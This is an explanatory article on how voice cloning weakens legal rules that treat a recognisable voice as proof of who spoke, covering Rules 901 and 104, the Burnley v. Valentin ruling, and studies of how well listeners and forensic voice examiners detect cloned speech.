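# Legal and institutional rules that depend on a real speaker's voice, now that voices can be cloned

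## How rules use a voice to identify a person

Voice cloning uses a machine to produce new speech that sounds like a particular real person. It matters to the law because many rules, and many routines in banks, shops and broadcasting stations, treat a recognisable voice as a sign that its owner was speaking. A court lets a jury hear a recording once a witness has said whose voice is on it. A bank or a seller acts on a spoken "yes". In the United States, a broadcaster that airs a candidate's voice may have to offer airtime to the candidate's rivals.

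Suppose a building contractor gets a voicemail in his client's voice approving another $4,000 of work. He does the work, but the client refuses to pay, saying she never left the message. Anyone settling the dispute has to decide whose voice it sounds like, who or what produced the sound, and whether the voice's owner agreed to the words.

For most of the history of recording, a listener who recognised a client's voice saying "go ahead with the work" could ordinarily assume that the client had spoken and had agreed to the work. Mimicry, spliced tapes and threats could make that assumption wrong, but they took skill or trouble, so rules could mostly ignore them.

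Now that voices can be cloned, whether a voicemail sounds like the client, whether she spoke it, and whether she agreed to it are separate questions. A stranger can type out the approval and have software speak it in her voice without her agreement. But the client might also have cloned her own voice to answer messages while she was busy, and typed the approval herself. Proof that a machine produced the sound therefore does not settle whether she owes the money. Even proof that she spoke the words may not settle it, since someone could have recorded them in another conversation and played them over the phone.

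Experiments also show that listeners' judgements of whose voice they hear can differ from their judgements of whether it is AI-generated. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) reports a study by Barrington and colleagues in which people took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. They recognised AI-generated speech as such only about 60% of the time, not far above guessing.

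### From a short sample to new speech

A cloning system is a text-to-speech program that takes a sample of the voice to imitate as well as the text to speak.

The program first turns the sample into a speaker representation, a set of numbers that stands for the voice. One method reduces the whole sample to a single list of fixed length. The encoder in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) does this for samples of any length, without a transcript. In ZONOS3-Mini, a small model from the San Francisco company Zyphra, the list holds 192 numbers (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). Its encoder follows a design for speaker verification, which automatically checks a claimed identity against a stored voice sample. The kind of software that recognises a customer's voice can therefore also produce the numbers that another program uses to imitate it.

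Other systems keep more of the sample. Mistral's *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a program that cuts the recording into 80-millisecond frames and replaces each with 37 codes, one mainly for what the speaker is saying and 36 for how it sounds. Three seconds of speech become roughly 1,400 codes. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can clone a voice either in real time from a single speaker representation or from a sample paired with its transcript, which keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

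Next, the model uses the speaker representation and the new text to generate codes for new speech, one frame at a time, with each frame depending on those before it. In Voxtral, a large network chooses the code for each frame's content, then a smaller network turns random noise into the 36 codes for its sound in eight steps. Finally, a decoder turns the codes into an audio file. The file contains no piece of the original recording, and the person may never have spoken any of the words in it.

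Voxtral and Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, according to their developers, so an ordinary voicemail greeting would be enough. Longer samples help somewhat. For the system in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), the average rating for similarity to the real speaker was 3.87 with a two-second sample and 4.03 with eight seconds, each with a margin of about 0.1. In *Alania-2*, a report on a commercial Turkish system, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) used a software measure of similarity on which a perfect match scores 1. The score rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but much longer samples made the speech garbled.

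These are the developers' own figures. An outside study, *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), compared Qwen3-TTS with three other systems on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The type of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system did. Qwen3-TTS led on intelligibility but trailed on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Software measures ranked the systems differently from human listeners. Three seconds is best read as the minimum length of the input recording, and a court could not infer from it how convincing a clone of someone shouting in a crowded room would be.

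Software that checks only how closely a voice matches a stored sample cannot reliably tell a person from a clone, because the clone can score as high as the person. Clark and colleagues report an average speaker similarity, across 55 test sets, of 81.2 out of 100 for their clones and 73.8 for genuine recordings of the same speakers. Part of that gap is an artefact of training the model to score well on the same measure, and genuine speech scored slightly higher on the noisier recordings from everyday settings.

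Access to voice cloning is no longer much of a barrier. Zyphra has released its model for anyone to download, and it generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone, starting within 800 milliseconds. Even when a company keeps control of its system, it can do little to check who may clone whose voice. For clones made on the spot from a short sample, Saygili and colleagues rely on the user's own statement that the speaker has consented.

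### What different rules depend on

Cloning affects rules about voices in different ways because the rules depend on different facts. Four kinds of these rules could apply to the contractor's voicemail.

If someone sues and offers a voice message as a client's own words, the issue under the law of evidence is whether the client left it. Resemblance to the client's voice used to be good evidence that she did. It is weaker evidence now that voices can be cloned, but it still counts for something, since a message that sounded nothing like her would be of little use as evidence.

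Suppose instead that the client is running for office and a radio station plays the message on air. Under the equal-time rule, a US broadcaster that lets one candidate use its station must offer rivals an equal opportunity. The question here is whether the candidate has appeared. Even if we know exactly how the audio was made, whether a clone can count as her "use" of the station depends on how the law defines that word.

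Rules on consent depend on whether a person agreed to something. They apply when a contractor claims that a client approved the work, when a bank takes a spoken instruction, and when a company wants permission to copy an actor's voice. Showing that the person spoke the words is evidence of agreement, and often the best evidence available. But a client who types her approval into her own voice clone has still agreed, and an actor who records a script for one purpose has not thereby agreed to any other use of the recording.

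Robocall rules require the least information about the speaker. US restrictions on automated calls cover artificial and prerecorded voices, whether or not they sound like a real person. Someone still has to establish that the voice was artificial. The caller usually knows this, but the person answering may not.

A remedy that works for one of these rules can therefore be useless for another. A perfect deepfake detector, one that never mistook synthetic speech for human speech, would settle whether a robocall used an artificial voice. It would also do much to help a court determine the origin of a recording, but it would not resolve the dispute between the contractor and his client over whether she had agreed.

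### Rule 901 and the two standards of proof

Evidence law has the most detailed rules on how sure anyone must be about a recording. In US federal courts, the party offering an item, called the proponent, must first authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. Under Rule 901(a) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (United States Code, 2011), the proponent must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" to that effect. What the evidence must support therefore depends on what the proponent claims. The contractor, who offers the voicemail as the client's words, needs evidence that the client spoke them. A prosecutor who offered the same file in a fraud trial as an example of a clone would need evidence that the voice was cloned.

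Rule 901(b) lists ways to meet the requirement. A witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what it appears to be, and someone who has heard a person speak before can identify that person's voice.

How much proof a judge must demand on a preliminary question of this sort depends on Rule 104, which contains two standards:

- Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides the fact. The proponent must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not true, a standard known as the preponderance of the evidence. In reaching a decision the judge may consider material that the jury could not hear, apart from privileged material.
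- Under Rule 104(b), which applies when an item is relevant only if some other fact is true, the judge does not decide the fact. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not, and the supporting evidence must itself be admissible.

Authentication falls under Rule 104(b), because the voicemail is relevant to the contract only if the client left it. People often call this the lower standard, and in practice it is, but the jury must still reach the same level of confidence. The standards differ in who must be convinced before the jury hears the recording.

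The two standards can produce different results in the contractor's case. He testifies that he has spoken with the client every week for a year and that the voice is hers. A reasonable jury could believe him, so his testimony meets the lower standard. The client then produces phone records showing no call from her number that day, and points to a video of her speaking on her firm's website that is long enough to supply a sample for cloning. A judge applying the higher standard has to weigh all of this, and the contractor's testimony shows only that the voice sounds like hers, as a clone would. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, reasons the same way in the note to a draft Rule 901(c) that it has not yet proposed. According to the note, testimony from a witness with knowledge meets Rule 901(a), but once the opponent has presented evidence of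 a deepfake, that testimony will not ordinarily show that the item is more likely than not authentic, because the witness may sincerely believe that a fake is real.

Under the current rules, only the lower standard applies, and the client would have to make her case to the jury. The note on Rule 104 in the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) gives the usual justification that the jury is as well placed as the judge to decide questions such as authenticity, with little risk of being misled. Daniel Capra, in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2024), adds that a juror who finds an item inauthentic disregards it, so it does no real damage.

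Both reasons assume that jurors can spot a fake, or at least that someone will show them why to doubt it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules itself writes, in the note to its draft rule, that deepfakes have become harder for jurors to detect. Judges are presumably no better at detecting them by ear. The stronger argument for giving the decision to the judge is that a judge can look at the phone records and any technical report before the jury hears a persuasive voice say "go ahead".

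Rule 104 is under revision. Its text does not state the preponderance standard, which the Supreme Court supplied in *Bourjaily v. United States* in 1987, and some courts have confused the two tests. In August 2026, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure published proposed amendments that would add the standard to Rule 104(a) and reword Rule 104(b) without making it stricter. The threshold for the contractor's voicemail would not change. Comments are open until February 15, 2027, and the amendments could take effect no earlier than December 1, 2028.

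### Accepting a fake and rejecting a genuine recording

Any rule that relies on a voice can lead someone to accept a fake or reject a genuine recording. The first error could make a client pay $4,000 because of words she never said, and the second could leave a contractor unpaid for work the client did order.

A stricter voice check stops more impostors but also turns away more of the genuine speakers it is meant to protect. Saygili and colleagues use a voice check for their closer, custom-trained clones. The person whose voice a customer wants to copy must read out a random sentence, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. At the threshold they chose, the check turns away 0.5% of genuine speakers and lets through 0.45% of impostors. The 0.5% figure is rough because it comes from only 84 genuine pairs of recordings, and a single rejection among 84 would already be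 1.2%.

More important, the impostors in that test were other people speaking in their own voices, so its error rate does not measure how often the check would accept a clone. The company blocks its own service from synthesising the sentence that a speaker has to read, but it cannot block other services from doing so.

Courts face the same trade-off but have no percentages to measure it. Capra expects many deepfakes to satisfy Rule 901's low standard. He also warns that their spread will encourage blanket claims of forgery, which could force a hearing on almost every video that a party offers. Writers on the subject use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gets from this general doubt when dismissing a genuine recording as fake. A stricter rule would give the client a better chance of escaping the bill even if she did leave the voicemail. Under the present rule, she may have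 to persuade a jury that a cloned voicemail is fake after they have heard what sounds like her approving the bill.

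## Identifying a caller by ear in Burnley v. Valentin

In March 2026, a federal court in Richmond, Virginia, decided a dispute much like the contractor's. John Burnley had brought harassment claims against his neighbours and the police. He settled with one neighbour, Jeffrey Walburn, after a conference in November 2023, and agreed not to contact Walburn's employers about him. On June 6, 2024, a man who gave his name as Tyrone Jackson called LiveWire, Walburn's employer at the time, and accused Walburn of stealing from the company and selling drugs. LiveWire recorded the call. Walburn asked the court to find that Burnley had made the call and broken the agreement.

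Burnley argued that the voice was either someone else's or an AI clone of his own, according to eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026).

Magistrate Judge Mark Colombell listened to the recording at a hearing on March 4, 2026. Walburn had already sworn in writing that he had known Burnley for about five years and had heard his voice on multiple occasions. On the stand, he described only "two or three conversations" four or five years earlier, plus hearing Burnley outside from time to time (Berman, 2026, *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake*). When Burnley asked him how he had recognised the caller, Walburn answered, "I have ears." The judge offered Burnley the chance to swear that the voice was not his, but Burnley declined.

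Two weeks later the judge ruled for Walburn. He first had to decide whether the file was a true copy of the call. Walburn and Dustin Roskam, a LiveWire manager, had described under oath how the company made the recording and how it reached Walburn, and had sworn that the court had an exact duplicate. Burnley wanted the names of all the employees who had access to the recording. The judge held that a gap in the chain of custody, the record of who has handled an item, does not defeat authentication if other proof shows that nobody altered the item in any way that matters.

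Roskam could confirm that the recording was accurate, but not who the caller was. If someone had played a clone of Burnley's voice over the telephone, LiveWire's recording of the call would still have been accurate.

So the judge also had to decide who was speaking, and Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Contract* (2026) gives his three grounds for concluding that it was Burnley. Burnley had refused to deny under oath that he had made the call, Walburn had recognised the voice, and Burnley had said in an earlier affidavit that he contacted FedEx, Walburn's previous employer, in 2023 and made nearly identical accusations about drugs. The judge found that Burnley had willfully broken the agreement and ordered him to pay Walburn's costs and reasonable legal fees.

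### What the rules ask of a witness who knows a voice

Judge Colombell relied on Rule 901(b)(1), the provision on witnesses with knowledge. Rule 901(b)(5) is more specific to voices. It allows a witness to give an opinion identifying a speaker's voice, based on having heard that voice at any time under circumstances that connect it with the alleged speaker.

The rule sets no minimum number of conversations. The witness may have heard the voice in person, on the telephone or in another recording, and may have first heard it after the disputed call. The witness needs no expertise, although a party can hire a specialist in forensic voice comparison. By this standard, Walburn's two or three conversations were enough.

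Rule 901(b)(6) covers telephone conversations, but only outgoing calls. A proponent can show that someone dialled the number assigned to a particular person and that the circumstances, which may include the answerer giving a name, indicate that this person answered. For a business, it is enough to show that the caller dialled its number and discussed business reasonably done by telephone.

The call to LiveWire was incoming, so this provision could not help Walburn. A name given by an incoming caller proves little, since anyone can give a false one, as this caller supposedly did. The contractor's voicemail also came from an incoming call. If he had called the client's usual number and heard her approve the work, he could have used Rule 901(b)(6). His evidence would then have depended less on his ear and partly on the telephone network, and cloning a voice does not by itself let a stranger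 answer someone else's telephone.

Courts keep the requirement for voice witnesses this low because the witness's identification only gets the recording admitted as evidence. An opponent can still argue that the witness barely knew the speaker, and the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, can give the identification little weight. A stricter rule would also exclude many genuine recordings. Often the only people who can identify a caller are those who have dealt with him a few times, and a dispute between neighbours over one call may not justify the cost of an expert.

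Courts seldom had to spell out another reason. Before cloning, a caller who was not Burnley was almost certainly another man who happened to sound like him or was imitating him. Someone who knew Burnley was somewhat less likely to mistake that man for him. Experiments can measure how much knowing the speaker helps, and whether it also helps with clones.

### Listening for the same person

People have never been especially good at recognising voices they have heard only briefly. In an experiment published by the psychologist Frances McGehee in 1937, 83% of listeners could pick out a stranger's voice a day or two after hearing it, but only 13% could after five months. Even when they don't have to remember a voice, listeners often mistake two recordings of an unfamiliar speaker for two different people, because the same person can sound quite different on another day or in another setting.

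*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), the largest recent experiment on how people judge who is speaking, gives a baseline for real speech as well as for clones. It collected about 125,000 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. For each judgement, a listener heard two clips, about two and a half seconds apart, and answered whether they came from the same speaker. The real clips came from interviews and podcasts, and a commercial program made the clones. In 78% of the judgements the listener could not name the speaker, so the results mostly describe how people judge strangers' voices.

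The 80% and 60% figures in the previous section come from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025). The researchers cloned the voices of 220 ordinary Americans with a tool from the company ElevenLabs, using two short recorded responses from each speaker. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who did not know that some voices were synthetic. The table gives the share of "same person" answers in both experiments.

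| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

The listeners in the 2025 study did much better with real speech than Tang and Groh's listeners, probably because the clips of each speaker were more alike. Tang and Groh took their clips from different recordings. When they used two segments of one recording instead, the share of "same person" answers rose from 69% to 91%. A witness comparing a telephone call with a chat over the fence years ago has the harder task of matching speech from different occasions.

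Despite that difference, in both experiments a listener's answer of "same person" was useful evidence that the speaker was not somebody else. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. In Tang and Groh's data, listeners answered "same person" 2.7 times as often for two real recordings of one speaker as for recordings of two speakers. In the 2025 study, the ratio for the median listener was about 9.

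A listener's identification does little to distinguish a real speaker from a clone. In both experiments, listeners answered "same person" only about 1.2 times as often for two real recordings of one speaker as for a real recording and a clone. If a judge thought it equally likely that Burnley had made the call and that someone had cloned his voice, a listener this accurate saying "that's him" should raise the judge's probability that Burnley had made it from 50% to about 54%.

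Walburn was not a listener in either experiment, so his own ratio could be higher or lower. But he testified that the caller "sounds exactly like him", and a witness who had heard a good clone would say the same.

### Listening for a machine

A court could ask the witness whether the voice sounds synthetic instead of whose it is. This works somewhat better. Barrington and colleagues played single clips, half real and half cloned, to another 300 people. These listeners judged 67% of the real clips and 39% of the clones to be real, so they answered "real" about 1.7 times as often for real clips as for clones.

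*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) found a similar ratio across a far wider range of programs. In an online game, 1,768 players judged genuine recordings and clips from 138 speech systems, and learned after each one whether they were right. They judged 39% of the clips from commercial systems to be real, compared with 64% of the genuine recordings. Clips from older kinds of system were easier to detect.

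Results vary across other experiments, partly because the clips differ. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers and estimated an average accuracy of 62% for audio, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), but that average comes from only eight results and has a wide margin of error. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked 50 British listeners to rate 40 real voices and their 40 clones, and found that the clones could sound as real as the people. The researchers had cut breaths and hesitations from all the clips, which may have removed some signs of a living speaker.

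In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues also found that median accuracy was higher for unscripted clips (77%) than for scripted ones (57%), though the unscripted clips tended to be longer. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. That may help someone who is still on the phone, but a court with a recording is limited to the questions asked during the call.

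Telling jurors what to listen for would probably not help them much. Müller and Choong's players, who were shown the right answer each time, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, then levelled off. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that a brief training session changed how listeners' brains responded to cloned voices but did not make listeners better at picking them out.

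The same game also measured how often players mistook genuine recordings for fakes. Accuracy on genuine clips was 64%, down from 73% in a similar game in 2021, while accuracy on synthetic clips barely changed, from 73% to 71%. Müller and Choong attribute the drop on genuine clips to growing distrust of recorded speech. Harder material may account for part of it, because some of the genuine clips came from collections that researchers released after 2021. Even so, players called more than a third of the genuine recordings fake, so an opponent who claims without evidence that a recording is a deepfake may find jurors ready to agree.

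### Friends, acquaintances and famous voices

Most of these listeners did not know the voice, whereas Rule 901(b)(5) assumes a witness who has heard it before. Familiarity helps with real speech, because people recognise a well-known voice from long-term memory and are less likely to mistake ordinary variation in it for a change of speaker. With clones, familiarity could help or hurt. A friend may notice an odd vowel that a stranger would miss, or may attribute it to a cold or a bad line, as friends do with real calls.

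Few experiments have tested this, and their results conflict. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers cloned a university professor's voice and played the clone to people who knew the original. They correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases.

López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, asked 28 Spanish listeners to tell real interviews with Spanish celebrities from cloned ones. Listeners were right 77% of the time when they knew the voice and 74% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a group. They also cite an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and about 80% for familiar ones.

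Knowing a friend's voice is different from knowing a celebrity's from television, and one experiment used friends. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. They rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Friends evidently heard something that strangers did not, and they liked a clone better the more it resembled the original. But listeners can rate a voice as less trustworthy without realising that a machine made it, and these listeners did not have to decide whether a call was genuine.

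If close familiarity does protect a listener, the protection should be greatest for spouses, relatives and old colleagues. None of these experiments tested listeners like Walburn, who had spoken to the man two or three times, years before. Rule 901(b)(5) nonetheless treats Walburn and a spouse alike when a court decides whether to admit the recording.

Walburn had reasons besides the sound to think the caller was Burnley. He testified that, given the lawsuits, the earlier calls to FedEx and the details in the recording, only one person could have made the call. That inference is sensible, but it means he may have heard the voice as Burnley's partly because he expected to. A judge who counts both the recognition and the details may therefore be counting some of the same evidence twice.

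### The objection to the ruling, and the evidence besides the voice

The reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules criticised the ruling in a memo for the committee's May 2026 meeting, included in the U.S. Courts agenda book. He mistakenly identifies the plaintiff, rather than the defendant, as the party offering the recording, but his criticism does not depend on who offered it. He accepts that knowing a voice may satisfy the low standard of Rule 104(b), but considers that standard too low where deepfakes are involved, because a clone can fool people who know the voice. He thinks the committee's draft rule, which sets a higher standard of proof, would have helped the judge.

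The experiments support him on the main point. Walburn's recognition was good evidence against another speaker and poor evidence against a clone.

A higher standard may not have changed the result. Judge Colombell decided without a jury, after a hearing, that Burnley had made the call. To hold Burnley in breach, the judge already had to find this more likely than not. The draft rule would also have required Burnley to make some showing of a deepfake before the higher standard applied, and he would not even deny under oath that he had made the call.

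Walburn's testimony showed that he knew the voice only slightly. Burnley's cross-examination added little, and no questioning of Walburn could have shown whether a clone had fooled him, because he would have been just as sincere if it had. The circumstances of the call, which did not depend on anyone recognising the voice, were more useful. According to eDiscovery Today, Walburn pointed out that Tyrone Jackson was the name of a former neighbour of Burnley's, and that the caller knew where Walburn lived, where he had worked and where he parked his work truck.

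By early 2024, a stranger could have afforded to clone Burnley's voice, since ElevenLabs offered the service for as little as $5 a month. But the stranger would also have needed a sample of his voice, a good deal of information about Walburn, the name of Burnley's old neighbour, and a reason to repeat the accusations Burnley had made to FedEx. Someone who knew the history of the quarrel might have had all of these. Burnley, who had sworn to the FedEx complaint himself, is still the more likely caller, and the judge could have reached that conclusion from a transcript of the call without hearing the audio.

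Other cases will have less evidence of who was speaking. A criminal court may not hold a defendant's silence against him, so a prosecutor could not use one of the three grounds in *Burnley*. Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes *USA v. Khalilian*, where the defence wanted to exclude a recording of threats because it might be a deepfake. The prosecution proposed to call a witness who knew the defendant's voice and could confirm that the recording sounded like him, and the court replied, "That's probably enough to get it in."

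## Forensic voice examiners tested on cloned speech

A party who doubts a witness's identification of a voice can hire a forensic voice examiner, as Burnley could have done. The examiner would have compared the call to LiveWire with a recording that both sides accepted as Burnley's, and assessed whether the same man was speaking in both.

Until 2026, hardly anyone had tested forensic voice examiners on cloned speech. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two working examiners in the Czech Republic, where only three people routinely did such casework. They recognised most of the clones made with an older open-source program but missed more than a third of those from a commercial service. One of them then examined 20 Czech recordings using the usual casework procedure. Sixteen contained synthetic speech, and for five of these the examiner's conclusions did not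 mention that the recording might include synthetic speech. In all five, the examiner's software results had favoured the real person as the speaker.

### How an examiner compares two voices

A person's voice varies from day to day and changes over the years. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites an analysis of Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, in which her vowels moved towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Different people can also sound alike. An examiner therefore has to consider both how similar two recordings are and how common their shared features are among other people who could have been speaking.

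Morrison and Thompson (2017), in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, explain the likelihood ratio with an example about hair colour. Witnesses saw a blond offender in Stockholm, and the police have a blond suspect. If the suspect is the offender, the probability that the offender is blond is 1. If the offender is someone else from the city, the probability is 0.8, assuming that perhaps 80% of people there are blond. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, so the hair colour is very weak evidence against the suspect. It would be much stronger evidence in Beijing, where few people are blond.

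The examiner first has to prepare the recordings. For a case involving Australian speakers, Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022) cut out other people's speech, distorted passages and anything the speaker had said loudly or in agitation (*Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*). One practitioner prepared the disputed calls and another prepared the recordings of the known speaker, so that neither could form an impression of whether the voices matched.

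Many examiners listen to pronunciation, rhythm and voice quality, and use software to measure the sound. They often measure fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, and formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish vowels. Combining listening with measurement is still the most common method, according to *From understanding to justifying*.

Automatic systems analyze all of a person's speech in a recording. The system Weber and colleagues tested measures the energy in 40 frequency bands a hundred times a second. A neural network, trained on about a million recordings of some 6,000 people, turns these measurements into 512 numbers, a speaker representation like those in cloning programs. The system does this for both recordings, then reduces each list to 120 numbers, keeping differences that separate speakers and discounting those that come from the telephone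 or microphone. A statistical model then scores the pair for similarity.

The score means little until the examiner has calibrated the system by running it on many other pairs of recordings made under conditions like those in the case. Some pairs come from one speaker and others from two. If a score is 200 times as common among the same-speaker pairs as among the different-speaker pairs, the examiner can report it as a likelihood ratio of 200.

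### Accuracy on genuine speech

Researchers often summarise a system's accuracy with its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly rejects same-speaker pairs as often as it accepts different-speaker pairs. An equal error rate of 5% means the system rejects five in every hundred same-speaker pairs and accepts the same proportion of different-speaker pairs.

A court that receives a likelihood ratio needs to know more than this, because a misleading ratio of 10,000 does more harm than a misleading ratio of 2. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, written Cllr, takes the size of the error into account. Sigona and Grimaldi (2023), in *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition*, give the formula, which in words is:

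Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

Here LR is the likelihood ratio that the system gives for each pair. If two recordings come from one speaker, a ratio of 100 adds about 0.01 to the average, while a ratio of 1/100, which wrongly favors different speakers, adds 6.7. Lower Cllr values are better, and a useless system that always gives a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of exactly 1.

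Sigona and Grimaldi tested four versions of a system on a simulated case and compared them with eleven other systems. The disputed recording was 46 seconds of a landline call with office noise, and the known recording was about two minutes of a police interview in an echoing room. Equal error rates ranged from 2.0% to 13.9%, and Cllr from 0.089 to 0.593. The best (lowest) figures came from one of the four versions, all tried on the same recordings, so they may slightly overstate its accuracy.

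An error rate measured on one set of recordings doesn't reliably predict the rate on another. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* reports that ECAPA-TDNN, the network design used in Sigona and Grimaldi's system, had an equal error rate of 0.87% on a standard benchmark. Their system's rate on the simulated case was 5.3% before they adapted it to recordings of that kind.

Short recordings make the task harder. For women's voices on mobile calls, Weber and colleagues measured a Cllr of 0.374 with five seconds of speech, 0.150 with 30 seconds and 0.095 with 90 seconds. Beyond that, more speech made little difference. Results for men were somewhat better. Five seconds could support likelihood ratios in the hundreds, and 30 seconds could support ratios in the thousands, but not much more. If the contractor's voicemail holds five seconds of speech, an examiner who reports a ratio of a million has overstated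 the evidence.

Noise and echo probably matter too. The system's Cllr was between about 0.06 and 0.12 with 45 seconds of speech from men on fairly clean calls. It was 0.208 with nearly the same length of speech on the noisy simulated case that Sigona and Grimaldi also used.

The three telephone formats that Weber and colleagues tested reduced performance less than one might expect, and none was consistently worse than the others. But *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025) reports that much heavier compression, to 1.5 kilobits per second, raised three systems' equal error rates from under 1% to about 10%. That data rate is roughly a ninth of the rate of one of the telephone formats.

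So a good system provides strong evidence about which of two people was speaking when the recording is long and reasonably clean, but none of these tests included cloned voices.

### What the two examiners heard

Malinka and colleagues used 45 English recordings of nine public figures and 20 Czech recordings of four. Each recording had four sentences. For each speaker, one recording was genuine, two were entirely synthetic, and two were genuine except for one synthetic sentence. The clones came from YourTTS, an open-source program released in 2022, and from the first version of the commercial service ElevenLabs, as it stood in 2024. Both programs worked from about three minutes of each speaker's voice.

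The examiners first listened through headphones, without forensic software or a known recording for comparison. They labelled each sentence genuine or synthetic and rated their confidence. The table shows the share of synthetic sentences they correctly identified, with both examiners' answers combined.

| Type of recording | Program | English | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences synthetic | YourTTS | 94% (68 of 72) | 84% (27 of 32) |
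| All four sentences synthetic | ElevenLabs | 65% (47 of 72) | 63% (20 of 32) |
| One sentence synthetic | YourTTS | 94% (17 of 18) | 100% (8 of 8) |
| One sentence synthetic | ElevenLabs | 39% (7 of 18) | 63% (5 of 8) |

The examiners' casework is in Czech, and they did worse on ElevenLabs in Czech too, so a weaker grasp of English cannot be the whole explanation.

The two examiners' results differed sharply, which the combined figures don't show. In Czech, Examiner A labelled all 16 sentences in the genuine recordings correctly, but caught only 4 of the 16 in the wholly synthetic ElevenLabs recordings. Examiner B caught all 16 synthetic sentences but also labelled 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. Depending on which examiner it relied on, a court could have accepted cloned speech or rejected genuine recordings.

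The label each used more often was therefore weak evidence. A answered "genuine" only 1.3 times as often for genuine sentences as for ElevenLabs ones, and B answered "synthetic" about 1.5 times as often for ElevenLabs sentences as for genuine ones. These ratios are no better than the 1.7 for ordinary listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment, although the clips were different and the Czech test had only four speakers. The rarer labels were more useful, because on these recordings A never called a genuine sentence synthetic and B never called an ElevenLabs sentence genuine.

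The examiners made 46 errors in the Czech test, 44 of them with low certainty and none with high certainty. A court that asked how certain they were would have had some warning that they might be wrong.

Another 82 people without forensic training had judged the same English recordings. Malinka and colleagues compared the groups with the F1 score, which combines the share of synthetic sentences that listeners catch with the share of their "synthetic" labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1. On wholly synthetic ElevenLabs recordings, the examiners scored 0.79 and the others 0.48. When only one sentence came from ElevenLabs, the examiners scored 0.35 and the others 0.29. When one came from YourTTS, the examiners scored 0.68 and the others 0.90. The examiners' expertise clearly helped only with the wholly synthetic recordings.

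### Clones in the casework procedure

In real cases, examiners have software and a recording of a known speaker, so Examiner A went through the 20 Czech recordings again with these tools, comparing each one with a separate genuine recording of the same speaker. The software compares speaker representations and returns a likelihood ratio for the two recordings coming from one speaker rather than two. Malinka and colleagues had told the examiner that some recordings were synthetic and asked the examiner to consider this possibility in the conclusions. In routine work, the examiner has no separate test for synthetic speech and may have no reason to suspect it.

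The four genuine recordings received likelihood ratios between 3.1 and 388, all favouring the real speaker. The four wholly synthetic YourTTS recordings all scored below 1, and the examiner flagged each as possibly synthetic.

The four wholly synthetic ElevenLabs recordings scored 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002. Three of these scores were within the range for genuine recordings. The examiner flagged only the two lowest-scoring recordings. The recording that scored 32.7 had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the known recording, a difference of more than four semitones. Real people also sometimes speak at a higher pitch, so a change in pitch alone does not prove that a recording is synthetic.

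Four recordings each contained one sentence cloned with ElevenLabs and three spoken by the real speaker. They scored between 6.6 and 85.7, and the examiner missed the cloning in three of them. The software gives one ratio for the whole recording, most of which was genuine. Careful listening sometimes made up for this. One recording with a YourTTS sentence scored 215, but the examiner flagged it after hearing something odd between the 13th and 17th seconds.

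In a contract dispute, the most dangerous kind of recording could be a genuine one with a single cloned sentence inserted. A dishonest contractor could take a client's voicemail asking about the building schedule and add a sentence in her cloned voice approving another $4,000 of work. An examiner could correctly report that most of the voicemail was the client's voice, and the contractor could present that finding as proof that she approved the work.

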